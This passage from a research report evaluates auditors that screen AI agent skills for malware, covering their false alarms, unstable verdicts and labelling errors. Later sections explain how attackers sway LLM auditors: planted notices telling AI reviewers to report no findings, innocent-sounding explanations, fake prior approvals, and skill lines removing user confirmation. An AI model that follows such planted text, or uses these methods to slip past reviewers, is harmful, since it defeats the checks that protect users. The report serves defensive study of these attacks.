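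### Setting a model to catch 99% of attacks

A hub might lower a detector's threshold to miss fewer attacks, accepting more false alarms in return. For example, it could flag every skill with a probability of at least 0.1 instead of 0.5. Huang and colleagues calculated what share of benign skills each detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 99% of the malicious ones. On the main test, SkillScreen flagged 22.6%, and every prompted model flagged at least about 87%.

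This happened because the models gave coarse scores. Across 1,947 skills, each model used between 13 and 60 different probabilities. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.02 to 30 malicious skills and 350 benign ones. No threshold can separate them, so the hub must either miss all 30 malicious skills or flag all 350 benign ones. To catch 99% of 1,500 malicious skills, the hub can miss only 15, so it would have to flag the whole group.

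Huang and colleagues note that asking a model several times, or using its internal probabilities, would give finer-grained scores. That would help only where the model had detected something wrong. Some skills that the benchmark labels malicious show no sign of it in SKILL.md, perhaps because the attack is in a script, and a model that reads only SKILL.md could reasonably score them as harmless. The last few percentage points of recall therefore depend partly on how the skills were labelled. At a slightly lower recall of 95.6%, GPT-5.5 flagged 34.7% of benign skills.

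### Why complete auditors scored higher

In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, skill-scanner caught between 88% and 95% of malicious skills, far more than GPT-5.5 caught here. The two results are compatible because the tests differed in several ways.

Huang and colleagues' models read only the first 8,192 tokens of SKILL.md and none of the other files. The length limit shortened only 17 of the 1,947 texts, but leaving out the scripts could greatly affect accuracy. A version of SkillScreen that also read the supporting files caught 99.0% of malicious skills and flagged 0.33% of benign ones. That test used only SkillTrustBench, so it doesn't show how much the extra files would help elsewhere.

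The blocking rules also differed. A single high-severity finding is enough for skill-scanner to block a skill, whereas GPT-5.5 blocked one only if it rated an attack more likely than not, and its prompt stressed legitimate explanations. Some of skill-scanner's extra recall came with false alarms on about one in six benign skills.

The remaining difference is the choice of skills, and a complete auditor, skill-vetter, has done just as badly on a different set of skills. The table shows its recall in Yang and colleagues' main comparison and on SkillSafetyBench, with the original instructions in both cases.

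| Model running skill-vetter | Main comparison | SkillSafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.4% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 66% |

Skill-vetter could read every file in these skills, so missing scripts cannot explain the drop. It raised few false alarms, at most about 8 on 112 benign skills. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, which suggests that a language-model auditor facing unfamiliar attacks is more likely to let them through than to block everything. Part of the drop may come from a disagreement about what counts as malicious. SkillSafetyBench was designed to test whether agents behave unsafely, and Yang and colleagues kept its labels.

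Skill-scanner provides better evidence that accuracy holds for unfamiliar skills. With Qwen3.6, it caught at least 85% of the malicious skills in each of the seven datasets in the main comparison, even though different people had built the datasets in different ways. Yang and colleagues did not run it on SkillSafetyBench.

False alarms may be a bigger problem on a live hub than in any of these tests. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's published reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that it recommended against installing 45.8% of them. In their benchmark, it had blocked between 7% and 22% of benign skills. Even if 17% of ClawHub skills were malicious, the highest published estimate for OpenClaw skills, and SkillSpector caught every one, it would still have recommended against about 35% of the others. Many of those may be careless or ambiguous skills, which the benchmark left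 out but a hub's operators still have to deal with.

### Different verdicts on the same skill

Yang and colleagues ran each of the four auditors three times with Qwen3.6 to measure how often auditors change their own verdicts. Results were least stable on the skills that Liu and colleagues had found on real hubs, a dataset with 95 malicious and 34 benign skills after relabelling. The table also shows how recall on this dataset depended on the model.

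| Auditor | Recall with Qwen3.6 | Recall with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Recall with GPT-5.4 | Verdicts that changed (Qwen3.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 91.6% | 92.6% | 38.9% | 16.3% |
| SkillSpector | 48.4% | 77.9% | 98.9% | 57.4% |
| skill-vetter | 87.4% | 90.5% | 66.3% | 33.3% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 72.6% | 9.5% | 47.4% | 64.3% |

AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on almost two-thirds of these skills. Language models choose their words partly at random, and small numerical differences on the server can alter the output even when the randomness is set to zero. AI-Infra-Guard may have been less stable than usual because it ran without the model's step-by-step reasoning. The skills were also hard to classify, since researchers had once labelled all 34 benign ones malicious. On the other six datasets, AI-Infra-Guard changed between 11% and 32% of its verdicts, and skill-scanner changed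 at most 6.3%.

Average scores hide most of this instability. In 23 of the 28 combinations of auditor and dataset, F1 varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or less. But an auditor that misses ten attacks in one run and ten different ones in the next gets the same score both times, so a stable score doesn't show someone installing a particular skill that its verdict is reliable. If a hub's auditor is this unstable, an attacker may get a rejected skill accepted by resubmitting it unchanged. Cisco's option of keeping only the findings that appear in most runs would make verdicts steadier, but the hub would have to pay for at least three audits each time.

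Changing the model had even larger effects. With GPT-5.4, SkillSpector had the highest recall in the table, but skill-scanner had its lowest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AI-Infra-Guard caught only 9 of the 95 malicious skills, although the same combination caught 79% of those in the other dataset of real skills. A hub therefore has to test its auditor and model together, and retest them whenever it changes either one.

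More often, changing the model reduces one kind of error but increases another. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher recall generally raised more false alarms. Ou and colleagues saw the same trade-off between auditors. AI-Infra-Guard and skill-vetter caught many kinds of attack but flagged substantially more harmless skills than Ou and colleagues' own system.

The extreme swings in the table may partly reflect how similar these skills are, since one actor made more than half of the original 157. If many of the skills are near copies, a model that misjudges one will probably misjudge most of them. The scanners that use only static rules also had extreme results on the 95 malicious skills, with two catching more than 95% and two catching less than 4%.

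### Errors in the answer key

Every score so far assumes that the labels are right. Yang and colleagues relabelled both datasets of real skills. They confirmed 95 of Liu and colleagues' 157 skills as malicious. The other dataset had 703 skills, of which 193 remained after they removed duplicates, and they confirmed 148 of those. Overall, they could not confirm about three in ten of the skills that earlier researchers had labelled malicious.

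Labeling mistakes like these can make an auditor look better or worse than it is. Judging from its published scores, Skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 blocked about 14 of the 34 skills that Yang and colleagues judged benign. Under the old labels, those false alarms would have counted as successes, and the roughly 20 skills it correctly passed would have counted as misses.

Constructed attacks have more reliable labels because somebody put the attack there on purpose, but those labels can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues studied the attacks that detectors had missed and found six constructed skills with no identifiable attack. Four of the six contained only harmless invisible characters. They looked only at misses, so they would not have noticed a mislabelled skill that every detector flagged.

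*MaliciousSkillBench* counts all 157 of Liu and colleagues' skills as malicious and rates the evidence for them as strong. Huang and colleagues' main test includes 61 of these skills, and SkillScreen missed 27% of those. If Yang and colleagues are right about the labels, some of those misses were correct verdicts. But their review is also one team's judgement, and a third team might agree with either. Holzbauer and colleagues studied the hubs in early 2026, concluded that no reliable set of labelled malicious skills then existed, and so treated scanner results only as alerts.

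### What a convincing test would need

A better test would use malicious and benign skills from the same hubs and months, all published after the auditor was finished. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, six of the 11 sources of malicious skills supplied no benign ones, so a classifier could do well by learning to recognise the source. At least two people would label each skill after reading the whole folder, without seeing any auditor's verdict. They would report the cases they could not settle instead of dropping them, because a hub still has to decide what to do with such skills.

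The testers would also fix the model, prompt and blocking rule in advance. Huang and colleagues set SkillScreen's threshold using familiar sources. At that threshold, SkillScreen flagged 8% to 11% of the benign skills from those sources and 56% to 64% of the benign skills from new ones. A hub that planned its staffing around the lower rate would have more than five times as many harmless skills from new sources to review as it expected.

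Reporting results for each source, and for each skill over several runs, would show weaknesses that an overall average hides. Testers should also check that an auditor found the actual attack, because an auditor can get credit for blocking a malicious skill for an irrelevant reason. *SkillSecurer* (2026) did this by planting attacks in skills, running the scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent on them, and having GPT-5.6 Sol compare each finding with the planted text. The researchers reviewed 64 of the model's decisions by hand.

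Skills that someone has checked and found harmless may be the hardest data to obtain. *MaliciousSkillBench* started with 48,217 candidate benign skills but accepted only 2,251, because for most of the rest the only evidence of safety was that a scanner or a hub had not flagged them.

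## Why audits pass malicious skills and flag harmless ones

An auditor may pass a malicious skill because it missed the attack, or because it detected the attack but rated it too minor to block. More rules or a model better at detecting attacks would help with the first failure, but not with the second, where the auditor has already described the attack in its own notes. Yang and colleagues manually reviewed the errors from their comparison of six detectors to see which failure was more common.

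### How the researchers traced each miss

For each malicious skill that a detector had passed, Yang and colleagues compared the attack in the skill's files with the detector's final report and intermediate logs. They counted the attack as recognised only if a finding identified the malicious behaviour or instruction itself, not just some other risk in the same skill.

They examined 3,178 misses. One skill can appear several times because they ran each language-model auditor with three models. They set aside 65 misses they attributed to labelling errors and four in which the detector had skipped the file containing the attack. The table shows the rest, with shares calculated from their counts.

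| Detector | Misses | Attack not recognised | Attack recognised but not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner (rules only) | 812 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| skillscan-security (rules only) | 119 | 77.3% | 22.7% |
| skill-scanner (rules only) | 560 | 76.1% | 23.9% |
| SkillSpector (rules only) | 421 | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| skill-scanner with a model | 185 | 35.7% | 64.3% |
| SkillSpector with a model | 446 | 30.0% | 70.0% |
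| AI-Infra-Guard | 399 | 11.8% | 88.2% |
| skill-vetter | 167 | 9.6% | 90.4% |

Static rules mostly failed to recognise the attack, while the language-model auditors mostly recognised it but let it through. skill-vetter has the highest figure in the last column but missed the fewest attacks of the four auditors that use a model, so a high figure there does not mean an auditor is worse.

SkillSpector's 70.0% may be too high. It includes 109 cases where the static rules alone blocked the skill but the full auditor passed it. Yang and colleagues identified these cases by the change in verdict, so the rules may sometimes have blocked the skill for a reason unrelated to the attack. If that were true of all 109, SkillSpector's share would fall to 46%.

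### What static rules overlook

In 1,120 of the misses by static rules, the detector had no rule for the malicious behaviour, or its rule did not match the way the attacker had written it. This is how skill-scanner's rules missed evilweather.

In another 482 misses, the attack was written in ordinary language. A skill called lost-bitcoin, for example, included instructions for users to install a helper program, as the ClawHavoc skills had, but no command that a rule could match.

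A rule did identify the attack in the remaining 310 misses, but the severity or total score was too low to block the skill.

### Attacks that auditors recognised and let through

The four auditors that use a model recognised the attack in 934 of their misses. The table shows why they still passed the skill.

| Reason | Misses | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Severity or score too low | 350 | skill-scanner, SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard |
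| No executable code in the skill | 182 | skill-vetter, AI-Infra-Guard |
| Outside the auditor's scope | 120 | AI-Infra-Guard |
| Finding removed by the model's review | 109 | SkillSpector |
| No direct harm | 85 | skill-vetter, AI-Infra-Guard |
| Finding dropped without explanation | 29 | AI-Infra-Guard |
| Treated as a problem of content quality | 20 | skill-vetter |
| Judged to be legitimate behaviour | 20 | AI-Infra-Guard |
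| Installation advised after a fix | 19 | skill-vetter |

Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill that uploaded customer data. skillscan-security, which uses only rules, reported the upload as undeclared network access but rated it medium severity, too low to block the skill. Severity-based blocking rules caused the same problem in auditors that use a language model.

In 182 misses, the auditor dismissed malicious instructions because the folder held no code that carried them out. Some of these instructions told the user to run a script hosted elsewhere. An agent acts on the text of a skill, so instructions can be harmful without accompanying code. The auditor's reasoning might suit an ordinary program, whose documentation does nothing by itself.

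AI-Infra-Guard dismissed 120 findings as outside its scope. For example, it detected that a skill called financial-analysis contained instructions to bias company valuations, but classified them as a compliance issue. The many exceptions in its rules may have caused some of these misses.

An auditor can also focus on a skill's immediate effects and disregard later ones. One skill's setup script changed the registry, the server from which the user's computer would download future software packages. skill-vetter identified the risk of tampered packages but passed the skill because the change itself caused no direct harm.

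In 19 cases, skill-vetter recommended installing the skill once the user had fixed the problem. In one of these skills, project-init, the setup script adds a command to the agent's settings that fetches and runs the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never uses the skill again (*MalSkillBench*, 2026). skill-vetter found the command and recommended removing it or checking the remote code first. But the published skill still contained the command, so anyone who installed it unchanged would run the attack. A careful user might follow the advice, but a hub that acts only on the verdict would accept the skill.

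Some of these errors reflect disagreement about what an auditor should detect. skill-vetter detected instructions to favour one vendor when evaluating language models, but classified them as dishonest output rather than an attack on the user's system. The researchers who built the test skills had labelled such manipulation malicious, and Yang and colleagues kept those labels. Hub operators who only want to block skills that steal passwords or damage computers might agree with skill-vetter's classification.

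The auditors failed to recognise the attack in the other 263 misses. In 39 of skill-scanner's 66, the instructions never reached the model because they were too long. SkillSpector assigns some patterns to its rules and tells its model not to report them, so an attack that the rules fail to match can go unreported. Occasionally, a model read the attack and accepted it as normal. For example, a skill for summarising YouTube videos told users to paste a script from an outside site into their terminal, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated this as an ordinary installation step and reported no threat.

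### What sets off false alarms

For each harmless skill that a detector had blocked, Yang and colleagues examined the most severe findings behind the decision, up to three per skill. Because skill-vetter does not state which findings led to its verdict, they picked up to three of its warnings at random. They sorted 2,790 findings by cause, from detectors with and without a language model.

| Cause of the false alarm | Findings | Share |
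|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials, settings or local data | 1,016 | 36% |
| Code that someone might be able to exploit | 522 | 19% |
| Mismatch between description and behaviour | 345 | 12% |
| Text that resembles a prompt injection | 284 | 10% |
| Installing software or running remote code | 261 | 9% |
| Files that the detector could not fully inspect | 175 | 6% |
| Conflict with the model's safety policies | 90 | 3% |
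| Concerns about other software the skill needs | 77 | 3% |
| Hidden or obfuscated content | 20 | Under 1% |

Access to secrets caused far more false alarms than obfuscation. Of the findings about credentials and local data, 47% concerned normal communication with a service, such as the phone-call skill clawcall sending its key back to the service that issued it. Another 39% concerned local tasks such as reading a configuration file. In the remaining 14%, the detector wrongly flagged a description, a placeholder or an unrelated word as access to sensitive data.

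skill-vetter raised more of these alarms than any other detector. They made up 297 of its 707 findings, which is unsurprising given the strict rules that spclaudehome wrote about credentials and outside servers.

Only 1% of the findings about exploitable code involved input that an attacker could control, and those were possible vulnerabilities, not signs of a malicious author. In 54%, the code used only local inputs, such as a file the user had chosen. In another 45%, the detector misread the material, for instance by treating an example in the documentation as code that would run.

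In 43% of the mismatch findings, the skill did differ from its description, but only because its author had overstated what it could do or requested broader permissions than it needed. Unit 42 proposes failing any skill that does something undisclosed. That could catch disguised attacks, but it would also block some skills whose authors were just careless.

Detectors sometimes mistook ordinary commands for prompt injection because skills consist largely of instructions. One harmless skill contained an instruction not to ask permission before moving to the third phase of a job. A detector flagged this as an attempt to bypass the user's control, although the line only let the agent continue a planned process.

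Yang and colleagues attribute about 640 findings in total, or 23%, to misread text, chance word matches or unsupported claims. In most of the others, the detector noticed something real but misjudged it. Misjudgment is therefore the main weakness behind false alarms, as it is behind the misses of language-model auditors.

### The same operation in honest and malicious skills

An auditor cannot tell from an operation such as reading a key why the skill's author included it. *MalSkillBench* therefore defines maliciousness as a relationship between what a skill does and the task it advertises. Reading a key is expected in a skill for a phone service but suspicious in a calculator. The auditor has to work out which actions the task justifies, and sometimes lacks the fact that would settle the question, as with city-forecast. An attacker can also advertise a task that seems to justify the theft.

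The helper script in Anthropic's official Office skills, soffice.py, shows how hard this can be. It starts the free office program LibreOffice on machines that block a type of local connection LibreOffice needs. To get around the block, the script can write a short C program, compile it and use the LD_PRELOAD setting to make LibreOffice load the result as it starts. Attackers use similar techniques to run their own code inside other programs.

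Gen Agent Trust Hub's *docx* (2026), a November 7 automated audit of the Word skill on skills.sh, describes all of this and rates the skill safe, noting that the technique serves a purpose in processing documents. The same service had already audited several copies of the skill on February 20. It gave one copy a warning, lowering the script's severity from high to medium because it considered the workaround necessary. It failed another, rating the script's severity high and describing it as "process hijacking".

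SkillSpector also flagged the script. ClawHub's *Docx Anthropic* lists SkillSpector's 11 findings on a copy hosted on ClawHub. One high-severity finding, with 98% confidence, is that compiling and loading this code is "unrelated to normal Word document manipulation". The findings add up to about 175 points under NVIDIA's published formula, far above the 51 needed for "do not install". None of the 65 security vendors that VirusTotal consulted flagged the copy.

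These audits do not measure consistency precisely, because the copies may differ and Gen's service may have changed between February and November. But the Gen and SkillSpector reports agree on how the script works and differ on whether handling documents justifies it. The script is probably legitimate, though it may carry some risk. Trail of Bits points out that it will load a file that already has the expected name in the temporary folder, so an attacker who could place a file there could run code through it.

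Holzbauer and colleagues found disagreement on a much larger scale when they compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one scanner and just 33 by all five. The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things.

Looking beyond the skill's folder can help. Holzbauer and colleagues had a model compare flagged skills with the documentation and up to three files from the surrounding GitHub project, for about one cent each. Few skills still looked suspicious afterwards. Two researchers reviewed 18 of the projects by hand and judged all benign. However, the method mainly tests whether the project looks legitimate and fits the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a convincing project and hide the malicious part elsewhere.

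### Why raising severities does not solve the problem

Yang and colleagues explain why raising the ratings would work badly when auditors recognise attacks but rate them too low. The rule that detected the customer-data upload, for undeclared network access, flagged 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones. If that finding were enough to block a skill, the detector would reject about 173 of the 591 benign skills in the test.

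skillscan-security already blocked half of the benign skills, so some of the 173 would not be new false alarms. But the benefit would also be small. Of the attacks it missed, skillscan-security had recognised only 27 and rated them too low. If the change blocked any others, it would do so because of a finding that had nothing to do with the attack.

*MalSkillBench* found the same trade-off between whole scanners, which it tested on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular benign ones.

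| Scanner | Recall | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry's scanner with a model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco's scanner with a model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| Snyk's scanner | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |

Scanners that use a model can infer an attack from the whole skill, but they also flag harmless skills that install programs or request keys. VirusTotal and Snyk's scanner mostly respond to explicit signs of an attack, so they rarely flag a harmless skill but miss attacks disguised as routine steps.

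Poor judgement can make both missed malicious skills and false alarms common. When Truong-Le and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner with Qwen3-8B, a small model, it flagged 40 of 60 benign skills and missed 12 of 80 malicious ones. Better judgement can reduce both errors, as it did when Yang and colleagues gave skill-vetter new instructions and GPT-5.4 then missed fewer malicious skills and raised fewer false alarms on MalSkillBench.

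### Remedies aimed at judgement

To reduce misses, Yang and colleagues recommend checking whether a finding describes a real attack before letting a model dismiss it as harmless or out of scope. They also recommend having a model read all of a skill's code and instructions, so that the model and the rules together leave no attack unchecked. Finally, they would have a model decide whether the findings justify blocking the skill, because fixed scoring can overstate or understate a threat.

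To reduce false alarms, they recommend asking whether an operation supports the skill's intended function. Auditors should also distinguish attacks from poor documentation, insecure code and breaches of a model's safety policies, and check that flagged text has the effect described in the finding.

The passages added to skill-vetter's instructions apply these ideas to particular errors. The auditor must assess the skill as supplied, before any repairs, which would rule out the conditional approval of project-init. The auditor must also find evidence of unauthorised access or disclosure, and identify the transfer's recipient or purpose, before treating a credential transfer as theft.

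Another of their instructions, which is riskier, tells the auditor to treat an uninspected archive as grounds for uncertainty rather than rejection. This is fair to honest authors, but the ClawHavoc attackers used a locked archive to keep scanners from examining their malware. An auditor that can only block or pass a skill can't express uncertainty, so a hub following this advice would also need a way to hold back skills with uninspected archives until someone has examined them.

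A more specific question can also help a model notice what a general audit misses. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied instructions that reduce human control over an agent, such as "proceed without asking the user". They estimate that about one in seventeen English-language skills contains such an instruction. Most of these instructions are there for convenience, but they remove a check that might catch a mistake or an attack.

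Sanko and Tian tested detectors on 400 passages, 61 of which loosened human control in this way. The scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, both using GPT-5.4, together caught 51% of the 61, and only 28% of their flags were correct. SkillSpector flagged safeguards, such as an instruction never to overwrite files silently. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 their own definitions and asked it directly about human control, it caught 61% of the passages that loosened it, and 71% of its flags were correct.

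Sanko and Tian conclude that the question these scanners ask limits them more than the model does. Their comparison favours the direct question, because it used the same definitions they used to label the passages, while the scanners were designed to find attacks. Even with those definitions, GPT-5.4 missed 39% of the instructions.

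## Whether explanations in the files sway the auditor

An auditor compares what a skill does with its purpose, usually as described by the author. An attacker can therefore supply an innocent explanation along with the attack. Researchers have measured how far such explanations sway language models, mostly by giving a model the same code with different descriptions. Nearly all of these tests concern vulnerabilities, which are exploitable flaws that programmers usually introduce by accident, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to malicious skills.

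### Commands and reassurances

Suppose an attacker has written city-forecast, the weather skill that sends a key to forecast-relay.example, and wants to get it past an auditor. The attacker could add a line telling any AI reviewer to report no findings, which is prompt injection and works only if the auditor obeys. The attacker could instead write that the key goes through a relay because the weather service limits direct requests. This gives the auditor no instructions but makes the transfer look normal, and if it changes the verdict, that is a framing effect.

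Telling an auditor never to follow instructions in the files, as Tencent does with AI-Infra-Guard, offers little protection against framing. The auditor still has to consider any explanation in the files, because an honest author might write the same one.

### Five descriptions of the same code

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, asked six models whether each of 497 files from real software projects was vulnerable. Of these, 247 contained a known vulnerability and 250 were repaired versions. The researchers worded the request in five ways. One was neutral, two suggested (weakly or strongly) that the file had a flaw, and two suggested that it was secure. The strong reassurance stated that the file did not contain the type of vulnerability being studied.

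The table shows the share of files that each model flagged as vulnerable after the neutral request and after the strong reassurance.

| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral | Vulnerable files, reassured | Repaired files, neutral | Repaired files, reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
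| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

After the neutral request, GPT-4o-mini called nearly every file vulnerable, including the repaired ones, so its high detection rate reflected little ability to tell them apart. After the reassurance, it called nearly every file safe, and its detection rate collapsed. The first four models in the table are now mainly of historical interest. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to sway, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection rate fell by about 22 percentage points, more than that of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weak suggestion that the code was secure lowered detection by less than two points in both Claude 4.5 models.

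Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 of the flags on repaired files and found that a quarter identified a different, genuine bug. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%. A model could also flag a vulnerable file for the wrong reason. Only 54% of Opus 4.5's detections after the neutral request identified the flaw the researchers had in mind.

In every model, the reassurance reduced flags on repaired files more than on vulnerable ones, so the models flagged less code overall but were no worse at distinguishing the two. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, reached a similar conclusion about eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They varied the wording of the task, the supposed author of the code and the result of a supposed earlier check. These cues changed how readily a model flagged code, and detections and false alarms rose or fell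 together.

In the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, the reassurance was part of the request, so it seemed to come from whoever ordered the audit. A model may have more reason to believe that person than the author of a suspicious file. But the result still matters to people who ask their own assistant about a skill, because they choose the wording. Shahriar and colleagues asked models either to verify that code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations. When asked for violations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 17 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and 23 points more of the repaired ones. People who ask an assistant to find problems in a skill, rather than confirm that it is safe, should likewise expect it to catch more problems and raise more false alarms.

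### Claims the auditor cannot check

Attackers can also invent a reputable author or an earlier approval. Shahriar and colleagues told models that a function was written by either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. The five open models' detection rate was about 18 percentage points lower, on average, when they were told the engineer had written the code. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected slightly more vulnerabilities in that case.

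A supposed earlier verdict had more influence on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its detection rate was 28 points lower when it was told that an automated analysis had marked the code safe rather than vulnerable. GPT 5.2 again did the opposite, with a rate about nine points higher after the safe verdict. Telling a model that code is safe can therefore increase detection, and an attacker who doesn't know which model a hub uses can't be sure of the effect.

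*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 kinds of explanation to see which work best at getting a model to approve vulnerable code. The researchers attached the explanations to code changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities, and eight models with access to the rest of the project reviewed the changes. The test was harder than ordinary review because at least one of two cheaper models had already approved the change in each of the 1,062 cases used.

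The models were better at rejecting explanations that they could check against the code. If an explanation mentioned new tests, for example, a model could see that the change contained none. But it could not look up an earlier discussion in which somebody had supposedly approved the change, or confirm that another program required it. When changes came with either of these two explanations, the weaker models rejected fewer than 35% of them.

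Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 resisted much better, though not completely. When GLM-5 accepted a change because of a supposed earlier approval, it usually rejected the same code when it came with a different explanation. The weaker group included DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which researchers chose for several of the skill auditors described earlier because it is cheap to run.

Melo and colleagues did not mention security in their instructions to the reviewers, so a dedicated security auditor might do better. They also did not test a version without an explanation, so they could rank the explanations but not measure how much harm each one did. The ranking is still worrying for a case like city-forecast, where an auditor cannot use the folder to check the claim about a relay.

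### Comments that failed to mislead

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that misleading comments made no statistically significant difference to how many vulnerabilities any of eight models detected. The test used 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability. The models reviewed the programs without comments, and then with comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 95% of the vulnerabilities without comments and 94% with them, and GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%. More elaborate comments, with named reviewers or references to real security standards, were no more effective at misleading the models.

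This is good evidence that a capable model doesn't simply believe a comment that contradicts the code. But the programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, and ordinary static analysis could detect every flaw. Shahriar and colleagues found that models were more easily swayed about vulnerabilities that took reasoning to detect than about those with a recognisable pattern. Thornton also wrote the comments in advance, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who privately tests and revises them. And because every program was vulnerable, a model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly with or without the comments.

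Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a case closer to that of malicious skills. In March 2026, the company found a script on its servers with thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers, written in several languages, that described the code as legitimate and harmless. The company calls this prompt injection, but the notices are more like framing because they offered reassurance and gave no commands.

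Cloudflare's researchers then inserted similar notices into 100 scripts that they had confirmed as malicious or abusive, most of them used for phishing or for relaying traffic. With 20 notices per script, none of the three most advanced models detected fewer scripts than before. One cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, while two others detected more. With 1,000 notices, most of the models flagged more scripts than they had without any, probably because so much reassurance is suspicious. Even without notices, though, each of the three advanced models missed at least a third of the scripts.

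Thornton and Cloudflare both tested fairly crude reassurances. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that simple claims of expertise or correctness gave an attacker almost no advantage against two AI code reviewers that real projects use. In one case, Claude Code wrote that genuine security engineers would not need to state their credentials in a comment.

### Removing the explanations

Explanations that gave specific technical reasons for a change were much more effective. Using them, Alexopoulos and colleagues got the same two reviewers to approve changes that reintroduced 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities. The researchers then removed the explanations and had the reviewers look at the code again.

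Programmers explain a change in a description, in a short message saved with the change, and in comments inside the code. Deleting the description alone restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases. In another 12, the reviewers rejected the change once the message and comments were also deleted. The reviewers had approved the remaining four changes in an earlier test without any persuasive text, so that text did not cause those misses.

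Cloudflare also recommends removing comments before an audit. Thornton advises against it because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when the misleading comments were removed. This is weak evidence that removing comments does harm, because 89% is the model's rate on code without comments, and Thornton's own analysis found that the difference was not significant.

A skill auditor can use only part of this defence. A vulnerability is present however the author describes the code, but whether a skill is malicious depends partly on what it is supposed to do. Ou and colleagues found that an auditor that doesn't work out a skill's purpose can miss most attacks. Deleting SKILL.md would also hide many of the attacks from the auditor, while the agent would still read them after installation.

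An auditor could still ignore text such as script comments, praise for the author and claims about earlier audits when judging a skill's purpose. It would have to check that text separately for hidden instructions, because an agent that opens the file may follow them.

### False assurances and false alarms

An auditor that has to read the author's claims can at least check them. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested how often models do this without being asked. The study used 916 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each paired with its repaired version. It ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations, each a particular model with or without step-by-step reasoning.

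The models received notes that appeared to come from a static analysis program. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a vulnerable function contained a safety check, or false alarms that a repaired function lacked one. One false assurance cited line 12 as the check, but that line only returned a value. Liu and Gao compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations, so the presence of a note alone could not explain the difference.

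False assurances lowered detection of vulnerable functions by up to 19 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for five of the eleven configurations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. They sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check, found it and correctly cleared the function.

The models' written answers suggest why. In an ordinary audit, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could therefore recognise most of the false assurances, but it often accepted them during an audit, much as people do when they rely too heavily on an automated tool. Alibaba's qwen-plus, by contrast, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

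These assurances were presented as coming from a tool rather than the code's author, so a model may have given them more weight than a stranger's comment. But some skill auditors also give a model the results of other software, such as a search of a malware database. If the search finds nothing, the model could wrongly treat that as evidence that a link is safe, when the database may just not include it yet.

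### Checking each claim separately

Liu and Gao first tried to make the models more sceptical by changing the audit prompt. The most promising version presented each assurance as something to verify. It raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, which could have been chance. Shahriar and colleagues likewise found that telling a model to ignore the surrounding context did not stop deliberate attempts to mislead it. Thornton had more success with a warning that comments were untrusted, which reduced the misses caused by misleading comments from 14 to 4, though those comments had rarely fooled the models even without the warning.

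Checking the claims in a separate request before the audit worked better. In Liu and Gao's method, the first request gives the model the code and a list of claims. The model marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line of code that settles it. The second request is for the audit and includes these results, with the refuted claims listed as contradicted by the code. In earlier trials, showing the model the refuted claims had helped more than silently leaving them out.

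The researchers fixed this method in advance and tested it once on 300 new pairs of functions. When the assurances were false, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. The rate for qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant. The method seems worth one extra request per audit, but two models are too few to show that it works in general. Melo and colleagues also recommend listing an author's claims first and then testing each one against the code or independent evidence.

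### From vulnerable code to malicious skills

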